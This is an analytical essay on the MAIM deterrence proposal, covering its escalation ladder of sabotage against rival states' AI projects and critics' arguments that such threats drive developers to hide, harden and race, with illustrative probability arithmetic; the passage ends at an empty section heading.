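# Does threatening to sabotage AGI projects push them into hiding, hardening and racing?

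## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how powerful states will treat one another's most ambitious artificial intelligence projects. According to the theory, rivals will preventively sabotage any state that tries to win dominance through AI, and states that expect such sabotage will hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of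 tasks, but writers on this subject often treat the two together because they expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

The proposal was a response to a different plan. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government race to AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Hendrycks explained his opposition in an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, so the United States could not count on a substantial lead, and that a Manhattan Project would be extremely escalatory. He also doubted that anyone could keep one secret, since satellites would pick up the construction and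 people would notice that several hundred top researchers were missing.

Deterrence is one part of the strategy he and his co-authors offered instead. They also want governments to keep advanced AI chips out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors, and they want the United States to make more of its own chips so it depends less on Taiwan.

### Why rivals would act

A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it would gain something like a vast staff of superhuman weapons scientists. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that the speed at which such a state could field new weapons matters more than any single weapon. Nuclear weapons might not protect its rivals. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, which can survive a surprise attack and hit back, and Hendrycks suggests that advanced AI might locate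 submarines and mobile launchers or make a good missile defence possible. That state would then hold a decisive advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist. Promises of good behaviour would not reassure rivals either. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

If the builder instead loses control of the system, every other state is also in danger, including the builder's allies. A rival government has a reason to intervene whether the builder keeps control or loses it, so it does not have to work out whether the foreign engineers are competent. Much of the strength of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument comes from this point.

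The authors expect the danger to come from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors autonomously rather than assisting human researchers as they do now. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with some 200 researchers. Once an AI system could do their work well, the company could run 100,000 copies of it at a hundred times human speed. A developer with a modest lead could extend it greatly before rivals caught up, which raises the chance that it would dominate them. Humans would also supervise little of the process, which raises the chance that they would lose control.

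Some analysts doubt MAIM's premise that a state could gain a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small gap into an enormous one. MAIM doesn't require certainty about this premise, because governments act on what they fear. For example, Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a first strike might leave states quick to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

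But someone in government does have to hold this fear. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that Chinese officials already thought this way. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The motive for sabotage is therefore better supported by argument than by evidence about any particular government.

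### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from quiet measures up to general conflict. They call any of these responses that disables a rival's AI project a "maiming attack".

Espionage is the lowest rung. Intelligence agencies find out where a rival trains its systems, on what scale, and how close it is to building something dangerous. They need little excuse to do this. Hendrycks described the United States as "basically an open book" in AI. Every higher rung depends on espionage, because a government that cannot find a project or tell how advanced it is cannot pick a target or judge whether to act.

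The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a project so that the resulting model performs worse than expected. The victim may not know whether it was attacked or had an ordinary engineering failure. This uncertainty makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes the warning less clear, because a developer who blames a bug has not learned that a rival objects.

In an overt cyberattack, the attacker visibly disrupts a data centre or the power plant that supplies it, giving up deniability to send a clearer signal. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants are the next step up the escalation ladder. Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless" because a state with good cyber capabilities could stop a project without them, and he and his co-authors deny that they advocate attacks. The highest step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens assets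 unrelated to AI or moves onto the existing ladders of military conflict.

The denial should be read alongside *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same writers' summary for general readers in TIME. It urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation, to expand its capacity for cyberattack and to step up surveillance of foreign AI programmes. It is consistent to want a threat to work without being carried out, as nuclear strategists have for decades. The Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* newsletter suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough. But a threatened developer sees a foreign government acquiring the means to wreck its work, and has to plan for the possibility that the threat is real.

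Others have since listed much the same options. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, wrote the report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he considers what the United States might do if China got to AGI first. He proposes infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and leaves missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. TechRadar's writer objected that China could claim the same right to attack American data centres. MAIM already assumes this, as the word "mutual" in its name indicates.

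An escalation ladder also needs a red line, the activity or capability that triggers a response. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as their main example. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval between recursion and superintelligence at months to years, and that if it turned out shorter, transparency between states would allow earlier red lines with wider margins. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. However, a company's move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research would be harder to see than a power grid going down, because it would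 happen inside the company's own buildings.

### Denial, punishment and the contrast with nuclear weapons

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a missile shield does. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs beyond the failure of the act itself, as nuclear retaliation does. A simple inequality shows the difference. Let *V* be the value that a government places on getting superintelligence first, *C* the cost of trying, and *p* the probability that sabotage stops the project. If denial is the only threat, the government gains on balance from going ahead when

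(1 − *p*) × *V* > *C*.

A threat of punishment adds an expected penalty, *S*, to the right-hand side:

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *C* + *S*.

MAIM works mainly by raising *p*. Punishment comes in near the top of the ladder, where the threatened losses go beyond the AI project.

Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues found a weakness here. A government loses its programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so obeying saves it little. Suppose that success is worth 100 and trying costs 5. If sabotage does no more than stop the programme, the threat deters only if sabotage succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping the programme. If rivals tie the threat to the riskiest methods, above all to an intelligence recursion, a developer has a reason to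 choose a slower method that is less likely to draw an attack. They also doubt that any government would press on against a robust response regardless of the consequences. That is a forecast about how leaders weigh risks, and a government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second might weigh them differently.

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither nuclear superpower dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, so it needs to know who attacked and have forces that can survive the first strike. Under MAIM a state instead acts before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and conclude that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage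 has reason for caution even if nobody could prove who did it. They also set MAIM a more modest goal, which is to hold off destabilising projects for some years until states can move to arrangements that they can verify.

Hiding and protecting retaliatory forces can help keep nuclear deterrence stable. A submarine that nobody can find, for example, guarantees retaliation and so removes the temptation to strike first. MAIM depends on AI projects staying visible and vulnerable to rivals, so hiding or protecting them would erode it, which matters a great deal for the critics' case.

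American policy may also work against MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, proposes a national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage of American AI systems, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. Its suggested responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are forms of deterrence by punishment. A government could adopt both this policy and MAIM, but it would then be punishing others for sabotage while reserving the right to commit it, and rivals would have little reason to believe that it accepted its own vulnerability.

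### A prediction and a recommendation

Debate about MAIM often conflates two claims. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes descriptive MAIM, the claim that mutual threats of sabotage are the default state of affairs, from normative MAIM, the claim that states should try to make such an equilibrium more likely and more stable. The original paper defends both. Its authors wrote in TIME that they expected MAIM to become the default regime, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the strategy, has called on policymakers to implement it.

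Hendrycks and Khoja later drew the line between the claims slightly differently. They describe the default as unstructured preemption, in which each state strikes when it becomes frightened enough, and MAIM as an ordered system that states could build from it. This lets them answer many objections by saying that they apply to races to superintelligence in general. In their view, poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

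The reply has some force, and it affects how to test the objection. If governments would threaten sabotage anyway, developers would already have reasons to hide, so showing that frightened developers hide proves little against the recommendation. A critic of normative MAIM has to show that open, organised threats make matters worse than the fear that would exist without them. Proponents also have to show that their measures would calm a contest that, by their own account, begins with fear.

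Those measures include states making their escalation ladders clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should also build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a power plant serving only a data centre does not black out a city. Hendrycks borrows this from the nuclear idea of city avoidance, under which the superpowers would target each other's military bases and spare the population. In addition, states should open their projects to some inspection, on the model of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspection of data centres as newer tools.

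The fourth request is that states refrain from fortifying their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a large data centre would add years and great expense, and they compare this restraint to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Hendrycks extends the argument to information security. He told Frazier and colleagues that protection good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, and that American companies would lose much of their workforce, since they employ many Chinese nationals and most staff have no security clearance. He also thinks it would make the situation less stable. This request is more demanding than the other three, since few governments ask their leading firms to remain open to foreign spies.

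The authors do not expect the standoff to last forever. Hendrycks said that states might, much later, accept the creation of a superintelligence under more agreeable conditions, such as a multilateral project with clear sharing of benefits.

### A forerunner and a second statement of the idea

The idea of attacking data centres to prevent dangerous AI predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in Time magazine for an end to all large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside such an agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The article drew alarmed coverage, including Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold a common ban,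 and he warned against framing anything as a conflict between national interests. Under MAIM, by contrast, each state threatens the others for its own protection, and the arrangement can begin without a treaty.

Two months after Hendrycks and his co-authors published, Barnett and Scher, two of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, described a scenario closer to MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI capabilities low by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. Barnett and Scher cite MAIM as a version of this scenario and agree that it may be a default, but they are much less confident that it would hold.

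They trace its stability to how well states can see into each other's projects (visibility), how reliably they can stop one (sabotage capability), and how long a state would need to advance in secret beyond the level that others tolerate (breakout time). The arrangement holds only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and respond within the breakout time. Barnett and Scher think that visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If a developer could reach a dangerous capability with a little further training on an existing model, rivals might get no warning. And if AI systems can already automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a state with limited computing power.

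Security in particular would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and disable it. Repeated attacks might make it too strong, since each side would fix the weaknesses that the last attack exploited, until perhaps no method of sabotage remained. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They prefer an international agreement to build the means of halting AI development, followed by a halt. Their worry about secret or hardened projects carries some weight because they share many of the premises behind MAIM, including the view that states have good reason to fear a rival's superintelligence.

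### The four responses that critics fear

A developer threatened with sabotage can try to make the threat less effective in several ways. It can conceal the project's existence, location, scale or progress from rivals. It can disperse training or research over many sites so that no single attack stops the project. It can harden the project against attack with underground facilities, air defence, cybersecurity or staff vetting. It can also race to finish before sabotage can stop it. In the inequality above, each of these steps is meant to lower *p*, the probability that sabotage stops the project, and the developer is willing to accept a higher cost, *C*, to achieve this.

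Critics object that threatening sabotage undermines the conditions that make the threat work. MAIM works only while rivals can see and reach each other's AI projects, but the threat gives each developer a reason to hide its project, harden it against attack, or finish it sooner. If enough developers do so, states end up in the hidden, fortified race that MAIM was meant to prevent.

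## The argument that threats drive projects into hiding and behind defences

A saboteur has to know that a project exists, recognise that it is dangerous, find a way in and do enough damage to stop it. A threatened developer can make any of these steps harder. If it does so by hiding, rivals also have worse information when deciding whether to attack.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little hiding might be enough. The probability *p* that sabotage stops a project is roughly the chance *f* that rivals identify the project in time, multiplied by the chance *s* that an attack on an identified project succeeds:

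*p* = *f* × *s*.

With the earlier figures, 100 for success and 5 for trying, the prospect of losing the programme deters a government only if *p* is above 0.95. If rivals spot 97 per cent of dangerous projects and stop 97 per cent of the ones they spot, *p* is about 0.94 and the threat narrowly fails. A government that also feared punishment or war would hold back at a lower *p*, so the exact figures matter little. But when the prize is very large, a developer needs only a modest chance of getting through, so imperfect hiding or defences can be enough.

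Critics made the parts of this argument separately, mostly between April and August 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered several of them together that September.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work and checked whether MAIM has each of them.

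| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | Unclear, because AI advances in small steps |
| Visibility | A state sees missiles coming in time to react | Developers may conceal projects, and rivals may misjudge the ones they see |
| Attribution | A state knows who attacked it | Hostile uses of AI may be hard to trace |
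| Surviving ability to respond | Very likely | Unknown |
| Success of the response | Very likely | Uncertain, because developers can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere |
| Control over the weapon | Warheads do not launch themselves | Developers might lose control of an advanced AI system |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how the standoff works | Few governments yet think in these terms |

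Hendrycks and Khoja think this comparison holds MAIM to the wrong standard, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They add that MAD has lasted even though events have strained its assumptions. Their reply deals with attribution but does less to answer the points about visibility and success. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack already knows the attack happened, and it can hit cities and bases in known locations. A state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to find a particular project, judge how far along it is and stop it before an unknown deadline. It therefore needs good information more than a retaliating state does, and a threatened developer can hide much of that information.

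A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, conceded that a state wishing to subvert MAIM would have "several attractive ways to do so", including hardening and dispersing its compute, concealing its progress, and threatening all-out retaliation against any attack. The commenter thought limited visibility was not yet a problem, because AI companies had terrible security and there were few frontier data centres, but that states would eventually have to deal with it. At least some proponents therefore accept that the incentive to hide exists, but differ from the critics over how strong it is and whether anything in MAIM can offset it.

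Wildeford and Delaney also write that, instead of accepting MAIM, the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for an enemy to tell how advanced they are or where to strike. The commenter called the retaliatory threat "effective hardening", since it protects a data centre without changing the building. The threat might also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war merely by hacking an American AI project.

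The two analysts call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm coordination on red lines and escalation. The strategy would also leave open the possibility of a decisive American victory. Domestic politics could favour it too, because opponents might portray negotiating under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail. The proposal shows that people who think about American policy saw concealment and hardening as a reasonable answer to a sabotage threat, and Chinese analysts could reason the same way, but it can't show what a government would do.

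### Secrecy, disinformation and false alarms

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examined the visibility problem more closely. It appeared in AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety funds and Hendrycks edits.

Arnold argues that if superintelligence would let one state dominate the other, both have strong reasons for extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, as the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. He also expects disinformation. China, for example, might release false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is, and might use AI to design the campaign. Arnold considers this rational because China would want both to avoid sabotage and to win, even though it would destabilise MAIM.

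A government with poor information might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. American agencies might, for instance, fail to notice a powerful new model architecture in China until it was too late to respond. In Arnold's example of an attack on a harmless project, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and activates its sabotage plans, although China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Concealment makes both mistakes more likely, because dangerous projects are harder to detect and rivals who know that some developers hide their work have less reason to believe an innocent explanation for what they do see.

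However, threats of sabotage did not cause the ignorance described in some of Arnold's evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that, by his account, cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, and senior American officials said that it had surprised them. Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because advances in algorithms, architectures or the use of data may matter as much. That would be true even if nobody were hiding from saboteurs, so the case supports Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that any race to superintelligence would face such problems.

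Rendall and colleagues made a related point in October 2026, arguing that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, and the two sides could go to war with each expecting to win. Sabotage that the victim doesn't notice may avoid immediate retaliation, but it leaves the victim overestimating its own strength.

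Arnold thinks China can probably monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic counterintelligence. However, Chinese firms increasingly release open models, which outsiders can examine. A threat of sabotage could lead American laboratories to tighten their security and Chinese firms to stop releasing their models. China would then lose most of what it can see, and the United States would lose one of its better sources.

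Arnold sees a fine line between spying to watch a rival's progress and spying to steal its secrets and get ahead. A company that finds a foreign agent in its network can't easily tell whether the agent came to watch, to steal or to prepare an attack, so it will presumably try to block all three. During the Cold War, the superpowers tacitly allowed each other some spying, but Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation.

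### A threat that needs the transparency it is supposed to win

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors had written that the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to act. But a state can threaten to respond to a forbidden activity only if it can tell when the activity is under way. If it needs inspections to tell, it must have them before it can make the threat that was supposed to secure them.

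A state might escape the circle by threatening things it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival agreed to inspections. Abecassis has doubts about this option because it seems to be unprecedented, states have reason to resist such blackmail, and anyone who obtained transparency this way would have to scrutinise it very carefully. It would also weaken the incentive to behave well, since a developer could stay well away from anything dangerous and still lose its data centre. Abecassis prefers to move the red line to something outsiders can monitor more easily, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, though he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

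Hendrycks and Khoja propose a different solution, in which deterrence can begin with what nations can do unilaterally and mature into international verification. In their account, a state first uses spies to get a rough picture of a rival's project. Threats based on that picture lead the rival to become somewhat more transparent, and the state can then use the better information to make more precise threats. They also doubt that states would adopt verification without a strong reason, and think deterrence would provide one.

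This weakens the circle only if espionage already gives a state useful information. Even then, the threat has to produce inspections before it persuades developers to shut the spies out. China may know enough about American AI to begin this process, but the United States may not know enough about Chinese AI if Arnold is right that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. A developer might also hesitate to admit inspectors, because a report that reassures a rival can help it choose targets for sabotage.

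### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider what would happen if the milder steps on the escalation ladder, covert sabotage and cyberattack, stopped working. They expect security at frontier projects to improve as the stakes rise, especially if governments back the projects. A project might use many AI systems to fix bugs until even a foreign state's top-priority operation failed, and better surveillance might stop insiders from tampering with it. Rivals could then threaten only missile attacks. They call this "a dangerously unstable situation".

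Their example shows how hardening and concealment could together raise the risk of nuclear war. A state believes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI system so far in a certain data centre. The state is mistaken, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its work. Cyberattacks can no longer stop the supposed project, so the state considers firing missiles at the building, which could start a nuclear war.

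Even imperfect defences could produce this outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it may be enough for some rivals to lose the ability to sabotage a project, or for attacks to get through but cause too little damage. They point out that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They present this as a danger of unmanaged races in general, but good cybersecurity is one of the things that could cause Russia to lose hope.

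That point may still be some way off. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies were generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a security scale whose upper levels cover operations by well-resourced states. They thought it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months could bring a company to level 4 or 5. They also left open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The argument depends heavily on the answer, because rivals will keep their milder options if attackers keep the advantage.

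It is also uncertain whether anyone would launch the missiles. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A developer could conclude that if rivals will attack only on clear evidence, it should hide that evidence. It would have most reason to hide intelligence recursion, which MAIM's proponents most want to detect.

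Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence on these grounds. A race without deterrence would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they say they can't determine which risk is greater. They think deterrence deserves further study, partly because a delay of some years would give researchers more time to work on controlling advanced AI.

### What hardening costs and what it reveals

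Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the expense of hardening counts in MAIM's favour, because a government that spends heavily on defences has less money left for research. A threat of sabotage could therefore slow a dangerous project even if nobody carried it out.

This reply accepts that the threat would cause some hardening, but it leaves out how much the defences reduce the rivals' chance of stopping the project. Suppose that new defences delay a project by a year but cut that chance from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. The project is then three times as likely to get through. The extra year might make up for this if the rivals use it to negotiate, but not otherwise. Defence may also become less burdensome. Hendrycks and Khoja limit their claim to the near term, and if AI systems take over much of the work of securing networks, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, the most advanced project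 will have the most labour available to protect itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a state hardens its project and refuses transparency and negotiation despite escalating warnings, other states will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. The underlying idea is sound. A threat of sabotage gives the owner of a harmless project a reason to show that it is harmless, so rivals should be suspicious of an owner who refuses to show anything.

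The inference works only if harmless developers are open about their projects, and many have another reason not to be, because they fear theft as well as sabotage. Strong network security looks much the same whether it is meant to stop thieves or saboteurs, and *AI Security Priorities* proposes a national strategy that covers both. A rival that treated strong security as proof of hostility would misjudge developers who were only protecting their property. Burying a project inside a mountain is a clearer signal, because it does not stop thieves from getting in through the network or the staff, as they usually do. Hendrycks and Khoja also require that the state refuse to negotiate, which makes the inference safer still.

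But rivals get no signal from a project that is successfully hidden. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that a nation could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground data centre. This might discourage digging that satellites can see, but it could also lead a determined developer to choose methods that are harder to detect, since rivals can't punish a project they don't know about. When visible hardening does reveal hostile intent, rivals still have to decide how to respond, and Hendrycks and Khoja say only that they could "justifiably consider sober next steps". If the project is already secure against hackers and insiders, those steps move closer to the missile strikes that worry Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

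Other strategists see protection as stabilising. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and proposes that the United States try to deter conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had both worked with Rehman on RAND's earlier criticism of MAIM.

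The simple case for their approach is that a government gains little from attacking a project that will survive the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, warning that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. Which of them is right depends on what the rival government believes. If it expects to remain secure after losing the race, it has less reason to attack a resilient project. But a government that expects the winner to dominate it may want to act before the defences are finished, while it can still prevent that outcome.

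### What the threat adds to secrecy that already exists

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers belong to any race to superintelligence. Testing that reply requires separating the secrecy that a threat of sabotage would cause from the secrecy that developers would want anyway.

Developers already have other reasons for much of that secrecy. A developer whose rivals can steal its model may lose its lead overnight, and Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Companies also keep their methods from competitors. These worries justify better cybersecurity, staff vetting and silence about algorithms on their own, so a sabotage threat adds little reason for them. Such precautions would weaken MAIM even if nobody had proposed it. The commenter who defended the proposal regarded stealing a model as arguably a kind of maiming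 attack, because theft narrows the gap between states. On that view, a company that locks out thieves also takes away one of its rivals' gentler ways of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is most convincing on this point.

Other measures make little sense as protection against theft. Putting a data centre under a mountain or giving it air defences does little to stop a thief. Spreading a project over many sites, or keeping spare copies of a model in case saboteurs destroy the original, gives thieves more places to break into. Competition can encourage a company to advertise a strong model to customers and investors, whereas a developer that fears sabotage has reason to understate its progress, as Arnold predicts. Fear of sabotage would be the main motive for these measures, which would also do the most to prevent a rival from finding a project or destroying it from the air.

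Still, some fear of sabotage would exist without MAIM, so MAIM is responsible only for what it adds. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a government, and that in an unmanaged race it expects a 30 per cent chance that sabotage will stop its project. Burying the data centre would halve that chance, which is worth 15. If burial costs 20, the government won't do it. Now suppose that open threats, and the cyber forces that rivals build to support them, raise the expected chance to 60 per cent. Burial is then worth 30, so the government buries the data centre because of MAIM.

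An organised threat could also discourage hiding. If rivals threatened to sabotage projects that began an intelligence recursion, a government that believed its project would be safe without one might put the chance of sabotage at only 10 per cent. Burial would then be worth 5, less than in the unmanaged race. The threat could thus encourage hiding among developers who plan to cross the red line while discouraging it among those who don't.

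Threats can have a calming effect only if developers believe that restraint will protect them. Developers must understand where the red line is, and rivals must be able to see that they haven't crossed it. Any capable state can build up its cyber forces and issue threats on its own, but it can't create these conditions without other states. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a similar difference when they write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The incentive to hide is likely to be strongest under the minimal forms, which states could adopt first.

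## The argument that threats reward finishing first

A developer that cannot hide or defend its project can still try to finish it sooner. Speed helps because rivals can threaten a project only until its owner holds a decisive advantage. After that, they could neither damage the project nor resist the state behind it. Mazarr compares this to a veto, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can prevent the strike. Most threats of punishment don't expire this way. For example, a government that invades its neighbour can expect sanctions however quickly it wins.

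### How speed improves a project's odds

Suppose each month brings a 15 per cent chance of an attack that cripples the project. The project then survives *n* months with probability 0.85ⁿ.

| Length of project | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.85¹² ≈ 14% |
| 6 months | 0.85⁶ ≈ 38% |
| 3 months | 0.85³ ≈ 61% |

If a project has a 15 per cent chance of being hit each month, a developer that cuts a year's work to three months becomes more than four times as likely to finish. The 15 per cent is only illustrative, and the example also assumes that the risk stays constant, that no project recovers from a hit, and that rivals do not react when a developer speeds up. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result a good deal.

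If projects can recover from attacks, both the threat and the reward for speed shrink. Suppose the developer loses only the month in which an attack happens. A 12-month project then takes about 14 months on average, and a developer has little reason to cut corners to avoid a two-month delay unless a rival is close behind.

The risk would also vary if rivals followed MAIM, because they would attack only projects that crossed a red line. Suppose a project spends nine months on ordinary work that nobody attacks, then three months on an intelligence recursion that carries the 15 per cent monthly risk. Its chance of finishing is 61 per cent, and hurrying the ordinary work would not improve it. Cutting the recursion to one month would raise the chance to 85 per cent. A threat to attack only after a red line is crossed therefore rewards haste only during the recursion, when the danger of losing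 control is greatest.

Haste may also provoke rivals. If squeezing a year's work into six months raised the monthly risk from 15 to 30 per cent, the chance of finishing would fall from 14 to 12 per cent. Working at that pace would improve the developer's chance only if rivals could not raise the monthly risk to about 28 per cent, nearly double its original level.

Developers would race to some extent anyway. Frelinger and Mueller trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and states could expect that without any threat of sabotage. But this expectation gives a developer a reason to stay ahead of its rivals, while the threat of sabotage gives even a developer with a comfortable lead a reason to finish sooner, because every extra month adds risk. In the constant-risk example, a team that added three months of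 safety testing to a six-month project would cut its chance of finishing from 38 to 23 per cent. Without the threat, a team two years ahead could do the same testing and keep most of its lead.

### Whether a state gains anything by stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that a developer expecting an attack would stop. In their RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they introduced the objection that a government gains little by obeying the threat. If they are right, its best remaining option is to continue and improve its chance of finishing before it is attacked.

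However, the objection treats stopping as a pure loss. The threats in MAIM are mutual, so a government that stops may get its rival to stop too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum provide payoffs that help to show how much this matters. To represent the view of people who favour racing, they give 4 to a state that races alone, 3 to each state if neither races, 2 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back while the other races. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the following is only an illustration. Suppose that sabotage would leave a lone racer with 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, racing alone is worth

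4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*,

which drops below 3 once *p* exceeds one third. The threshold in the earlier example was 95 per cent, and most of the difference comes from the value of mutual restraint. The threat can be fairly unreliable and still work if a government thinks that sharing the future with its rival is nearly as good as winning, and trusts the rival to hold back as well. If it thinks neither, the RAND objection stands.

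Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as a form of racing, because mutual deterrence makes each side slow its own development as well as its rival's. They say this requires leaders on both sides to already believe that going too far would bring sabotage or war. They add that the slowdown would be temporary, since algorithms and hardware would keep improving until developers no longer needed large data centres to advance.

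Attacks and the fear of them might lower both countries' average speed even if each developer worked as fast as it could between attacks. A long pause might also shorten the final dash, because a developer that eventually broke the rules would start with better algorithms and chips.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

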